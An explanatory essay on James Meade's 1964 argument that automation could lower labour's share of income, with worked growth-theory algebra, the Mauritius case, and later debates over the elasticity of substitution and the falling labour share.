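# James Meade on automation and labour's share of income: the economics behind his 1964 warning

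## Meade's growth theory of 1961 and what sets labour's share

James Meade (1907–1995) was a British economist. He belonged to the Cambridge group that debated John Maynard Keynes's new ideas in 1930–31. During the Second World War he and Richard Stone drew up Britain's first full national accounts, and he later held chairs at the London School of Economics and at Cambridge. He won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 1977 for his work on international economic policy, but Atkinson and Weale (2000), in *James Edward Meade*, judge him equally influential in debates about domestic policy. In 1964 he warned that automation could lead to most of a rich country's income going to a few property owners.

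Meade's warning concerns the labour share, Q, which is the fraction of an economy's output that goes to workers. The capital share, U, is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. Meade had set out a framework for thinking about both a few years earlier in *A Neo-Classical Theory of Economic Growth* (Meade, 1960), where he asked what determines how fast an economy grows. Catalogues disagree about the book's date. The publisher gives 1960, while Green (1963), in *Recent Contributions to the Theory of Economic Growth*, gives 1961 for the first edition and 1962 for the second. Earlier theory of this kind mostly compared two economies at rest that differed in a single respect. Meade wanted to follow one economy through time as its capital and population grew and its techniques improved.

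### The assumptions

According to *El modelo de crecimiento de Meade* (1966), a working paper from ILPES, a Latin American planning institute in Santiago, Meade's model economy has no foreign trade or government, and every market is competitive. Firms use capital, labour and land to make a single good, which can be consumed or used as capital. Each of these factors is uniform in quality, and firms can substitute one for another up to a point. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling all three factors doubles output. A monetary authority holds the price of the good steady, and wages and rents adjust until all labour and land are in use.

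Green describes two goods, machines and a consumption good, where ILPES has one. This difference does not affect what follows as long as the economy can swap production of one for the other at a fixed rate, because the two then behave as one good. Full employment matters more, because it means a new machine cannot put anyone permanently out of work, so any harm to workers has to come through the wage.

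The marginal product of labour sets the wage. It is the extra output from employing a little more labour while everything else stays the same. A competitive firm keeps hiring as long as one more worker adds output worth more than the wage, and stops when the two are equal. Capital and land earn their marginal products for the same reason. Green saw this as a main disagreement of the period. Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist and one of Meade's sharpest critics, took competition to mean only that the rate of profit is the same in every industry in the long run, while Meade added that every factor earns its marginal product.

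### The growth equation

Write Y for output, K for capital and L for labour. Let w be the wage and v the marginal product of capital. (In a one-good economy a unit of capital costs one unit of output, so v less depreciation is also the rate of return, r.) Over a year output can rise because there is more capital, because there is more labour, or because techniques improve. ILPES adds up the three effects, with ΔY′ for the extra output that better techniques would yield from unchanged factors:

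ΔY = v·ΔK + w·ΔL + ΔY′

Dividing through by Y, then multiplying and dividing the first term by K and the second by L, gives

ΔY/Y = (vK/Y)·(ΔK/K) + (wL/Y)·(ΔL/L) + ΔY′/Y

Now vK is the total income of the owners of capital, so vK/Y is the capital share. In the same way wL is the wage bill and wL/Y is the labour share. With g for growth rates and g_T for the rate of technical progress, the equation becomes

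g_Y = U·g_K + Q·g_L + g_T

Land has no term because its quantity is fixed, though landowners still receive the remaining share, 1 − U − Q. Subtracting g_L from both sides gives the growth of output per head:

g_Y − g_L = U·g_K − (1 − Q)·g_L + g_T

Suppose capital receives 30 per cent of output, labour 60 and land 10. Suppose also that capital grows at 4 per cent a year and labour at 1, and that technical progress adds 1 per cent a year to output. Output then grows by 1.2 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.8 per cent a year, and output per head by 1.8.

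The shares act as weights because workers are paid their marginal product. If employment rises by 1 per cent, each new worker adds the wage, w, to output, so output rises by 1 per cent of the wage bill. That is Q times 1 per cent of output, or 0.6 per cent when Q is 0.6. If employers had enough power over the labour market to pay less than the marginal product, Q would understate what extra labour adds and the weights would be wrong.

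Labour's share, Q = wL/Y, is also the wage divided by output per head (Y/L), or the marginal product of labour divided by its average product. It falls whenever wages grow more slowly than output per head, which can happen while wages are rising.

The equation also shows why long-run growth depends on technical progress. ILPES considers an economy with a constant population and no technical progress. Output then grows at v times the fraction of income saved, and v keeps falling as capital accumulates on fixed amounts of labour and land. In its example, output is ten times the square root of the capital stock. When capital rises from 25 to 100 and then to 10,000, its marginal product falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.05, and growth slows towards zero. Capital's share of output, however, remains one half throughout. Capital increases 400-fold while each unit comes to earn a twentieth as much,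 so capital's total income grows twentyfold, the same as output. Whether the share stays constant in other cases depends on how easily firms can use capital in place of labour.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures that ease. It is the percentage change in the capital-labour ratio that goes with a 1 per cent change in the wage relative to the price of using capital. The lower σ is, the more trouble firms have finding a use for more machines per worker, and the cheaper machines have to become relative to labour before firms will take them on.

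John Pitchford's chapter in Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004), *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*, uses a production function with two factors, capital and labour, and a constant σ that can take any value. This makes it easy to calculate how the shares change. The table shows the effect of doubling capital per worker when labour's share starts at 60 per cent and technology is unchanged.

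| σ | Wage relative to the price of using capital | Labour share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | rises fourfold | 75% |
| 1 | doubles | 60% |
| 2 | rises by 41% | 51% |

This is the substitution effect, the change in factor shares that more capital per worker causes when technology stays the same. Chilosi and Gomulka (1969), in *Technical Progress and Long-Run Growth*, state that the faster-growing factor gains share when σ is above 1 and loses share when σ is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant.

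The wage rises in all three rows because each worker has more equipment. In Pitchford's most extreme case, σ is above 1 and saving is high enough for capital to outgrow the workforce for ever. Labour's share then heads towards zero even without technical progress, but the marginal product of labour keeps rising. In this two-factor model, accumulation alone cannot make workers poorer, even though it can make labour's share very small.

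### Labour-saving bias

New techniques can change labour's share of income. Meade classified them using a method from John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932), which compares the marginal products of capital and labour before and after a new technique is introduced, with capital per worker held constant. If capital's marginal product rises relative to labour's, the progress has a labour-saving bias and capital's share goes up. If the ratio stays the same, the progress is neutral and the shares don't change.

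A labour-saving technique may reduce labour's marginal product, or raise it by less than capital's. Chilosi and Gomulka show that the rate of technical progress equals the growth of the two marginal products, with the quantities of capital and labour held constant, weighted by the factor shares. Suppose capital's share (U) is 0.4 and labour's (Q) is 0.6, and a year's new techniques raise capital's marginal product by 5 per cent and lower labour's by 1 per cent. Technical progress is then 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 per cent. The economy can produce more from the same resources, but the competitive wage is lower than it would have been without the new techniques.

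Substitution and bias both act on the shares, and Chilosi and Gomulka, who build on Meade's book, separated them. They derived an equation for the growth of each share in an economy with two factors. Subtracting one from the other gives a compact rule, which is theirs in substance and does not come from Meade:

growth of U/Q = ((σ − 1)/σ)·(g_K − g_L) + bias

The bias term is the growth of capital's marginal product relative to labour's, with capital per worker held fixed. The rule follows because U/Q is capital per worker divided by the relative wage, w/v. A 1 per cent rise in capital per worker raises the relative wage by 1/σ per cent, while labour-saving bias lowers it.

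Suppose σ is 0.5 and capital per worker grows at 3 per cent a year. The substitution effect then lowers U/Q by 3 per cent a year, in labour's favour. The bias in the example above raises U/Q by 6 per cent (a 5 per cent rise against a 1 per cent fall), so the net effect is a rise of 3 per cent. The extra capital raises the wage by 2.4 per cent and the new techniques lower it by 1 per cent, so wages grow at 1.4 per cent while output per head grows at 2.6 per cent. Labour's share falls from 60 per cent to about 59.3 per cent in the first year.

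A fall in labour's share is not enough to show whether σ is above or below 1. Capital accumulation alone can explain the fall only if σ is above 1. Labour-saving progress can explain it even if σ is well below 1, provided the bias is strong enough to outweigh the substitution effect. Estimates of σ are therefore very important to the later dispute over why labour's share fell.

Technical progress can also change σ itself, which Chilosi and Gomulka treat separately from bias. They found that, with a constant-elasticity function, progress can be labour-saving, neutral or capital-saving at any value of σ. A wave of inventions could in principle be strongly labour-saving and also make men and machines harder to substitute for each other.

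In the long run, if the saving rate is constant, σ is above 1 and progress is neutral or labour-saving, labour's share tends to zero. Growth also speeds up without limit as long as techniques keep raising capital's marginal product. It speeds up because the growth equation puts increasing weight on capital, which saving can multiply, and less on labour, which grows only with population. In this model, easy substitution and labour-saving inventions raise growth through the same shift towards capital that lowers labour's share.

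### What Meade did with these tools

Meade's best-known result concerns steady growth. As Reisman (2018) summarises it in *James Edward Meade*, if the elasticity of substitution is 1 and technical progress is neutral, income grows at a constant rate once capital and income are growing at the same rate. Under those conditions, both terms of the two-factor rule are zero, so labour's share cannot change. Meade himself called this "a special case", and automation can reduce labour's share only outside it.

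Chilosi and Gomulka credit Meade with extending Hicks's classification from two factors to three, and one of the book's appendices covers the elasticities of substitution between three factors. Once land is included, a single elasticity of substitution (σ) no longer describes the technology, because capital may replace labour easily and land hardly at all. Capital's share can then rise at the expense of landowners, while the two-factor rule covers only the split between capital and labour.

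Another chapter deals with "The Rigidity of Machinery". In the basic model a firm can spread its existing capital over any number of workers, but a real loom built for one operator may produce no more with two. ILPES says only that the chapter introduces rigidities that arise from fixed capital goods. If firms can vary the number of workers only when they design new equipment, substitution is slow, and σ is lower over a year than over a generation. Chilosi and Gomulka thought the long-run relation between bias and growth would probably still hold with rigid machinery, since old machines wear out and are replaced. They did not prove it, and said that the mathematics was hard and the likely reward small.

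### The Cambridge objection

Robinson reviewed the book in 1961 and complained, in a line Reisman quotes, that Meade's procedure "insulates the analysis from contact with reality". The review reflected an objection she had published in 1953–54, which started two decades of argument between economists at Cambridge in England and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harcourt (1972), in *Search for a Will-O'-The-Wisp*, reprints the passage in which she calls the production function "a powerful instrument of miseducation". She wrote that students are taught that output depends on labour (L) and capital (K), then hurried on before they can ask what units K is measured in.

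The difficulty is real, because an economy's capital consists of lorries, lathes and office blocks, which can only be added up by value. A machine's value depends on the rate of return, r. A machine that yields 100 a year for ten years is worth about 772 when r is 5 per cent and about 614 when r is 10 per cent. Valuing it at its cost of production does not help, because production takes time and the cost includes interest. In the theory, the quantity of capital was supposed to determine its marginal product, which in turn determined r. If the quantity already depends on r, the explanation is circular.

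Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, retell an example that Paul Samuelson of MIT published in 1966. There are two ways to make champagne. The first takes 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. The second takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. At an interest rate of zero the first is cheaper, 7 against 8. Between 50 and 100 per cent the second is cheaper, because the first ties up so much labour for two periods. Above 100 per cent the first is cheaper again, because compound interest adds so much to the cost of the second's earliest 2 units. So firms choose the first technique at low interest rates, switch to the second, and return to the first at high rates. Capital per worker falls when the interest rate falls to just below 100 per cent, so σ computed from that part of the example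 would be negative.

Neoclassical economists replied in several ways. Trevor Swan, one of the founders of modern growth theory, imagined capital as a construction set whose pieces firms can reassemble instantly and without cost. He acknowledged in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956) that these were "very artificial assumptions by which the main difficulties might be dodged". Robert Solow of MIT tried to do without a quantity of capital and asked only what return society gets on a little more saving. Luigi Pasinetti, on the English side, answered that this too works only if one tacitly rules out cases like the champagne, which Solow disputed. Samuelson had hoped in 1962 to show that many kinds of machine could behave like one, but his proof assumed that every industry uses capital and labour in the same proportions, which amounts to assuming a single good. In 1966 he conceded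 that the simple account "cannot be universally valid".

In general equilibrium theory, which solves for all prices at once, each particular machine still earns its own marginal product. But the theorists gave up the claim that a factor must become cheaper when there is more of it. Christopher Bliss found no support for that claim in 1975. Solow's lasting defence of one-good models was empirical. He argued that they capture the main features of growth well enough to be useful.

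Robinson thought a different objection was more important. She argued that one cannot learn how an economy moves from one equilibrium to another by comparing the two positions, and Meade had set out to describe that movement. He partly agreed, writing to Hicks in July 1961 that his model was "quite incomplete" because it avoided the problem of imperfect foresight, but that it was still worth doing what one could.

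Robinson's measurement objection doesn't affect Meade's own algebra, because the machines in his model are all alike and K is simply a count of them. It matters when the two-factor rule is applied to a real country. Capital per worker then has to be calculated from valuations, and part of any change in it may reflect a change in r rather than in the number of machines. Estimates of σ and of bias therefore have the same problem. Measuring the labour share avoids it, since this requires only the wage bill and the value of output. The objection is therefore much stronger against explanations of a fall in labour's share than against the evidence that it fell.

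## The 1964 argument that automation could impoverish workers

Meade set out his warning in lectures to students in Stockholm in May 1964. *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (Meade, 1964) begins with two functions of wages, which signal to employers how scarce labour is and provide the income that most people live on.

To allocate labour efficiently, the wage should equal labour's marginal product, because workers then end up where they add most to output. Machines that don't earn enough to cover the wages of the workers who run them fall idle, which is efficient if labour is scarce. But the efficient wage need not provide a decent income. Since Meade again assumed full employment, the danger to workers in his argument is low wages rather than unemployment.

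### Mauritius, the extreme case

Meade had led a British colonial survey of Mauritius, and Atkinson and Weale think his report on the island greatly influenced the lectures. Sugar made up 99 per cent of the island's exports. A few rich families, mostly of French origin, owned the big factories and most of the best land, while comparatively poor labourers, mostly of Indian origin, worked the estates. After malaria was eliminated in 1946–47, the population began to grow at 3 per cent a year. Meade calculated that the workforce would grow by half within 15 years.

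Efficiency required a very low wage. Estates could weed their cane by hand or with imported herbicide, and low wages encouraged them to do it by hand. Tea needed more workers per acre than sugar, but it had to compete with tea from Ceylon and East Africa, where wages were lower. However, unions were using wages to claim part of the estates' profits, so the sugar wage rose by about 45 per cent between 1956 and 1959 while the cost of living stayed the same.

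Meade then considered the extreme case of a country so crowded that one more worker adds nothing to output. The efficient wage there is zero. Everyone can work at that wage and national income is as high as possible, but all of it goes to the owners of property. If the country sets a wage that people can live on, some workers lose their jobs and the economy produces less than it could.

His gloomy forecast for Mauritius proved wrong. Subramanian (2001), in *Mauritius*, reports growth of 5.9 per cent a year between 1973 and 1999. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.5 in 1962 to 0.37 in 1986–87. Greenaway and Milner (1991), in *Did Mauritius really provide a 'case study in Malthusian economics'?*, also compared his predictions with the outcome and found his pessimism unjustified.

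The story is less damaging to Meade's economics than it looks. He had argued that Mauritius must develop manufactured exports and that cheap labour would be its only initial advantage. The export-processing zone, a set of tax and customs privileges for exporting firms, did much to develop those exports. It came to provide 36 per cent of employment, and Subramanian notes that it relied heavily on women, whose legal minimum wage was lower than men's. Neveling's *Genealogies of a miracle* traces the zone back to Meade's own commission, which had recommended privileges for pioneer industries and a development bank. Mauritius was also lucky in its export markets. European buyers paid about 90 per cent more than the market price for a guaranteed quantity of its sugar, and textile quotas held back its competitors.

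Meade underestimated how many new jobs there would be in Mauritius. That matters for automation too, because a displaced worker's wage depends on what other work is available.

### Where marginal and average product part

In a rich country, output per head normally rises as firms add machines, techniques improve and workers get more training. Meade's central point was that wages don't necessarily rise with it. Output per head, or the average product, determines how much income there is to share, but wages follow the marginal product.

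Suppose ten workers in a factory produce 1,000 units a day, and adding or removing one worker changes output by 20. The competitive wage is 20 units, so the wage bill is 200 and labour's share is 20 per cent. New machines then raise output to 2,000 units, which doubles the average product. If an extra worker now adds 25 units, the wage rises by a quarter, but labour's share falls to 12.5 per cent. If an extra worker adds only 15, the wage falls by a quarter and labour's share falls to 7.5 per cent.

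Meade wrote that automation, in economists' terms, probably meant fast technical progress with a marked labour-saving bias. He thought it clear that output per head "might well" rise relative to the marginal product of labour, in which case efficient pricing would give property owners an ever larger share of output.

It takes more to lower the wage than to lower labour's share, because the wage equals Q times output per head, and growth in output per head can offset a considerable fall in Q. If output per head doubles, the wage falls only if Q drops below half its old level. A labour share that started at 85 per cent would have to fall below 42.5 per cent. If it fell only to 75 per cent, the wage would rise by 76 per cent, and workers would be much better off than before despite losing relative to owners.

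Meade gave a condition under which the wage could fall in absolute terms. Each year, new machines have to employ both the people added to the labour force and the workers released when firms scrap worn-out machines. If the new automated machines needed fewer workers than these two groups combined, the total demand for labour could fall even as the stock of capital grew.

Suppose a workforce of 1,000 grows by 10 a year, and scrapping old machines releases another 50 people. New machines must then employ 60 people. If they need only 35, the other 25 have to find the next best work. Meade's examples are working with machines that firms had given up as obsolete and doing jobs that need no machines, such as domestic service. Employers will offer that work only if the wage is low enough to make it profitable. How low the wage must be depends, as in Mauritius, on how good the next best work is.

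Meade called this an "extreme case" that "could conceivably" happen. He thought even the milder claim, that automation would worsen the division between wages and property income, was "possible, though not certain". O'Neill (2015), in *Piketty, Meade and Predistribution*, says Meade predicted a "relentless consequence" of technology, which is firmer than anything in the lectures. O'Neill's other phrase, "inspired armchair hunches", is more accurate. Meade had no data on what automation was doing to wages, and he was writing when labour's share was high and inequality historically low. By his figures, the richest 1 per cent's share of personal wealth had even fallen, from 69 per cent in 1911–13 to 42 per cent in 1960.

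Meade wanted people to consider a world in which output per hour was very high, a few owners received nearly all the output, and most workers were "relatively (or even absolutely) worse off than before". People usually wondered instead how they would fill their leisure once an hour or two of work a day was enough.

### From a lower earnings share to greater inequality

A smaller share for labour need not make personal incomes more unequal. If everyone owned the same amount of property, each person would lose as a worker and gain as an owner. Meade therefore needed a link between the division of income and the distribution of property, and he wrote it as a formula:

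i = p(1 − q) + l·q

Here q is the share of total personal income that comes from earnings, so 1 − q is the share that comes from property. For a group such as the 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes, p is its share of all property income, l its share of all earnings, and i its share of total income.

In Britain in 1959, the top 5 per cent received 66 per cent of property income (p) and 17 per cent of earnings (l). With earnings at 85 per cent of personal income (q), their share of total income before tax was 0.66 × 15 + 0.17 × 85, or about 24 per cent. If automation lowered q to 75 per cent and left p and l unchanged, their share would rise to 29 per cent. The last column of the table is a new calculation that extends Meade's figures to an economy where only a quarter of personal income comes from work.

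| Group with the highest incomes | Share of property income (p) | Share of earnings (l) | Share of total income, q = 85% | q = 75% | q = 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 47% | 6% | 12% | 16% | 37% |
| Top 5% | 66% | 17% | 24% | 29% | 54% |
| Top 10% | 73% | 27% | 34% | 38% | 62% |

The size of this composition effect depends on the gap between p and l, which is 49 percentage points for the top 5 per cent. Every 10-point fall in q therefore adds about 5 points to their share of income. This is a modest increase for a large change in q, and the effect is also small in later work on automation.

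The figures are rough, as Meade said in an appendix. Property income was less than 8 per cent of the personal income declared for tax, but tax returns left out, among other things, capital gains from profits that companies had kept. His corrections raised the share to about 16 per cent, which gives a q of roughly 85 per cent. He also reported that 5 per cent of people received 92 per cent of property income, a figure that comes from ranking people by property income alone. The 66 per cent in the formula comes from ranking them by total income, so its top group includes some high earners with little property.

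Holding l constant is the weaker assumption. Part of people's earnings is a return on the cost of their education, and Meade quoted American estimates in which education made up 40 per cent of the country's physical and educational capital in 1957. He also thought automation might make it most productive to train a few technicians very thoroughly, in which case earnings would become more concentrated as well. With q at 75 per cent, a rise in the top 5 per cent's share of earnings from 17 to 25 per cent would lift their share of total income from 29 to 35 per cent, a larger increase than the fall in q had caused.

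Meade called his worst case the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and gave no figures for it. If automation drastically reduced q, he wrote, Britain would become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius". The automated industries would be extremely profitable and need few workers. Everyone else would compete for jobs providing what the very rich wanted, and many would become butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. Wages would fall until the rich found it worth hiring everyone, so there would be no mass unemployment.

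The formula also explains why he cared so much about ownership. If everyone had equal property, the top 5 per cent of earners would receive 5 per cent of property income. A fall in q from 85 to 25 per cent would then lower their share of total income from about 15 to 8 per cent, and automation would make incomes more equal. openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership* describes Meade's later ideal, in which the community would own half of the nation's assets and pay the return to citizens as a dividend.

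### A wage floor and the elasticity of substitution

Meade discussed four responses: a wage floor set by unions or by law (a "Trade Union State"), taxes on the rich to support the poor (a "Welfare State"), widely spread private property (a "Property-Owning Democracy"), and public ownership that pays every citizen a dividend (a "Socialist State"). In the lectures, he discussed the elasticity of substitution, σ, only when objecting to the wage floor.

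Meade guessed that automation might simultaneously raise output per man, make men less important relative to machines, and make it harder to substitute one for the other, which means a lower σ. He again called this "possible, but not certain".

A lower σ would make a wage floor less harmful inside an automated industry. If each machine needs a fixed crew, the owner cannot run it with fewer people when wages rise, so the increase comes out of profits. By the definition of σ, a 10 per cent rise in the wage relative to the price of using capital reduces the number of workers per machine by about 10 per cent when σ is 1, and by about 1 per cent when σ is 0.1.

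Jobs in the rest of the economy have no such protection. Many industries can still vary the number of workers per machine, and a wage floor gives them a reason to reduce it. Others can't avoid relying heavily on labour, so a wage floor raises their costs and prices relative to those of automated industries. Customers then buy less from them, and employment falls even if no firm changes its methods. This would affect personal services most. Because customers can switch between products, σ may be much higher for a whole economy than for an automated factory.

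Meade thought the outcome would depend on how far the floor reached:

- If it covered only the automated industries, it would create a privileged group of workers. Everyone shut out of those jobs would compete for the remaining ones and push wages there even lower.
- If it covered every job and governments did not let inflation erode it, some people would have no work at all.
- If governments or unions also limited how much each person could work, the available jobs would go round. Meade thought this better than the other two outcomes but wasteful, since people who wanted to provide services for one another would not be allowed to.

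### Two routes from 85 to 75 per cent

Meade did not say how long a fall in q from 85 to 75 per cent might take. The share rule from his growth theory gives a rough estimate if q is treated as the labour share, Q. Meade noted that the two would be equal in an economy without a state. They were fairly close in Britain in 1959, since labour received about 81 per cent of net national income.

If labour's share, Q, falls from 85 to 75 per cent, the ratio of capital's share to labour's, U/Q, rises from 0.18 to 0.33, an increase of 89 per cent. The table compares two ways this could happen, with capital per worker growing at 3 per cent a year in both.

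| | Labour-saving progress | Accumulation alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Effect of more capital per worker on U/Q | −3% a year | +0.6% a year |
| Labour-saving bias | 5% a year | none |
| Growth of U/Q | 2% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Time for Q to fall from 85 to 75% | about 32 years | about 106 years |

Labour-saving progress produces the same fall in labour's share in a third of the time that capital accumulation takes, even though the growth of capital favours labour throughout in that case. Accumulation is slow because a σ of 1.25 is only a little above 1. The accumulation case is also believable only with some neutral technical progress. Without it, capital per worker would grow more than twentyfold over the 106 years, while output per head would not quite double.

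Meade guessed that automation would lower σ, but the lower σ is, the stronger the labour-saving bias must be for labour's share to fall as he feared. If automation lowered σ for the whole economy from 0.5 to 0.25, growth of 3 per cent a year in capital per worker would reduce U/Q by 9 per cent a year. A bias of 5 per cent would no longer be enough to offset this, and labour's share would rise.

Wages rise on both routes. Combining the growth equation with the share rule gives the growth of the wage (Meade did not write this formula himself):

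g_w = g_T + U·((g_K − g_L)/σ − bias)

Wages fall only if the bias towards saving labour outweighs both technical progress and the growth of capital per worker. With technical progress of 1.5 per cent a year, output per head in the labour-saving case rises by about 94 per cent over the 32 years, and wages rise by about 71 per cent.

At the start of that route, when capital's share is 15 per cent, the wage would fall only if the bias exceeded 16 per cent a year. Once capital's share had reached 75 per cent, a bias of just over 8 per cent a year would be enough. Meade's extreme case is therefore very hard to reach from the Britain of 1959, but becomes easier to reach as labour's share falls.

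## The measured fall in labour's share and the dispute over its cause

When Meade gave his lectures, labour's share was rising in much of the world. Atkinson (2014), in *After Piketty?*, cites a 1969 study by Heidensohn that found a "rising trend of labour's relative share in a large number of countries" between 1948 and 1963. Under the share rule, fast accumulation of capital raises labour's share if σ is below 1, so firms' heavy investment after the war may be one reason for the rise. Meade was warning that the trend could reverse.

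Labour's share of income has fallen in the United States. The official share for businesses outside farming was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). By the second quarter of 2026 it had dropped to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

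A wider measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all the income earned in the economy. It stood at 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) forecasts that 2026 will be the first year below 50 per cent since records began in 1929. This measure is lower partly because it does not count self-employed people's earnings as pay.

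The fall in labour's share since 2000 has left workers a good deal worse off relative to owners. At the old share, they would have earned 21 per cent more from the same output. But American output per hour has risen by much more than that, so the United States to date resembles Meade's milder case, in which wages still grow.

Most of the fall also came before generative AI. Phillips's figures show the share mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise dates the recent productivity gains to before AI.

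### Cheaper machines

The best-known study of the fall outside the United States is *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013), by Karabarbounis and Neiman, two economists then at the University of Chicago. They collected data on 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of figures between 1975 and 2012. They concentrated on companies, which produce about 60 per cent of world output, because company accounts list pay separately. For the self-employed, statisticians have to guess the split, since a shopkeeper's income is partly a wage and partly a return on the shop. A former self-employed musician, who now writes the econjared newsletter, recalls in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the money felt like earnings and not like profits.

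Labour's share of companies' output fell from about 64 to 59 per cent worldwide. It went down in 42 countries and up in 17. Of the eight largest economies, only the United Kingdom had no statistically significant decline. This fits poorly with Meade's warning, which he illustrated with British figures.

Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation starts from the price of investment goods such as computers and machinery. Relative to consumer goods, they became about 25 per cent cheaper after 1975, with most of the drop after 1980. When the cost of using capital falls by 1 per cent, firms use about σ per cent more capital per unit of output. Their spending on capital therefore changes by about σ − 1 per cent:

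growth of U ≈ (σ − 1) × fall in the relative price of investment goods

Cheaper machines, like accumulation, therefore raise capital's share only if σ is above 1.

They estimated σ by comparing countries. Labour's share had generally fallen further where the price of investment goods had fallen faster, and the strength of that relationship implied a σ of about 1.25. Their six main estimates averaged 1.28, and all were significantly above 1. The comparison includes a constant that absorbs any trend common to all countries, so a worldwide fall in both prices and labour shares could not by itself produce the result.

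With a σ of 1.25, a 25 per cent fall in price would raise capital's share by about 6 per cent, from 36 per cent of output to a little over 38. That accounts for roughly half of the five-point fall in labour's share.

This is a story about the substitution effect. Technical progress matters in it, but only by making machines cheaper, so that firms acquire more of them. Karabarbounis and Neiman's formula shows what they left out. With v for the cost of using capital, A for the productivity of a unit of capital, and a for the weight of capital in the production function, it reads (ignoring profits)

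U = a^σ · (A/v)^(σ − 1)

Meade's labour-saving progress is closest to a rise in *a*, which increases capital's share whatever the value of σ. Karabarbounis and Neiman treated *a* as fixed. If *a* rose everywhere at once, their constant term would absorb the effect, leaving it in the half of the decline they could not explain.

The formula also limits Meade's argument. When σ is below 1, inventions that let one worker do the work of two are labour-saving in Hicks's sense, but they also make investment more attractive. If saving brings v back to its old level, U returns to its old level too. For labour's share to stay down, the inventions have to change the weight of capital, for instance by letting machines do work that only people could do before.

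The estimate of σ itself has two weaknesses. When Karabarbounis and Neiman used labour's share in the whole economy instead of in companies alone, its relationship with prices was no longer statistically significant, and they could no longer rule out a σ of 1. They attributed this to the poorer quality of economy-wide data. They also used the price of investment goods as a proxy for the cost of using them, but in their model that cost also depends on the interest rate, which they assumed was constant in the long run.

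Glover and Short (2020), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, addressed the second weakness. They used growth theory to derive a fuller measure of the cost of using capital, then repeated the comparison between countries. The trend in this cost was only weakly correlated with the trend in labour's share, and in most samples the two moved in opposite directions. This implies a σ near or below 1. They concluded that the earlier, higher estimates came partly from an omitted variable, and that more capital per worker cannot explain the worldwide fall.

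### Piketty's capital-income ratio

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) also needs a σ above 1, but begins with saving instead of the price of machines. When growth is slow, wealth accumulates relative to income. Capital's share is then

U = r × (K/Y)

which is true by definition. Suppose capital is worth three years of income and earns 7 per cent, so that its owners receive 21 per cent of income. If capital grows to six years of income, their share depends on how far the return falls.

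| σ | Return on capital afterwards | Capital's share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 13% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 26% |

Piketty observed that capital had grown relative to income since the 1970s and that capital's share of income had also risen. From this he inferred a σ between 1.3 and 1.6. The inference is valid only if technical progress had no labour-saving bias during those decades.

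Matthew Rognlie objected in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) that Piketty's σ is not the one that most economists estimate. Piketty measured income after subtracting depreciation, the part of output that only replaces worn-out capital. Most estimates of σ refer to output before that subtraction. Depreciation doesn't shrink as capital becomes more plentiful, so the net return falls proportionally faster than the gross return. The two elasticities are related by

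net σ = gross σ × (capital's net share ÷ capital's gross share)

Suppose capital receives 36 of every 100 units of output and 14 of those 36 go on depreciation. Capital's net share is then 22 out of 86, or about 26 per cent. Even Karabarbounis and Neiman's gross σ of 1.25 would become a net σ of 0.89, which is too low for Piketty's mechanism. The mechanism would need a gross σ above 1.4.

Rognlie also found that housing accounted for nearly all of the long-run increase in capital's net share in the large rich economies. When land in a city becomes scarcer, housing values and rents rise relative to income, even if nobody has built anything. This raises Piketty's ratio, although firms haven't substituted capital for labour. It is an example of Robinson's measurement problem, since the value of capital can change without a change in its quantity.

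In 2015 Piketty conceded that a model with several sectors, large changes in relative prices and shifts in bargaining power was a better guide to recent decades than a single production function. That makes his account more plausible, but it removes the simple link from saving to capital's share. The concentration of housing wealth may still matter a great deal for inequality between people.

### Direct estimates of σ

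Because σ and the bias both affect the shares, economists cannot determine σ from one country's history alone. They have to assume something about the bias or find places where firms faced different wages or capital costs for reasons unrelated to technology.

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval took the latter course in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021). They estimated substitution within a factory by comparing capital per worker in American factories across areas with higher and lower wages. They then added the effect of customers switching to less labour-intensive factories when wages rise, which Meade had raised in his objection to a wage floor. Their estimate of σ for American manufacturing, including both effects, was between 0.5 and 0.7. They concluded that faster capital accumulation could not explain the fall in labour's share of manufacturing income.

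Michael Knoblach and colleagues (2020) combined 77 studies of the United States and put the long-run σ for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) gathered 3,186 estimates from 121 studies of many countries and found an average of 0.9, which they judged too high. Researchers are more likely to discard an implausibly low or negative estimate than an implausibly high one, which pushes up the published average. Comparisons between countries, the method Karabarbounis and Neiman used, also tended to give higher estimates. After correcting for such problems, Gechert and colleagues arrived at 0.3.

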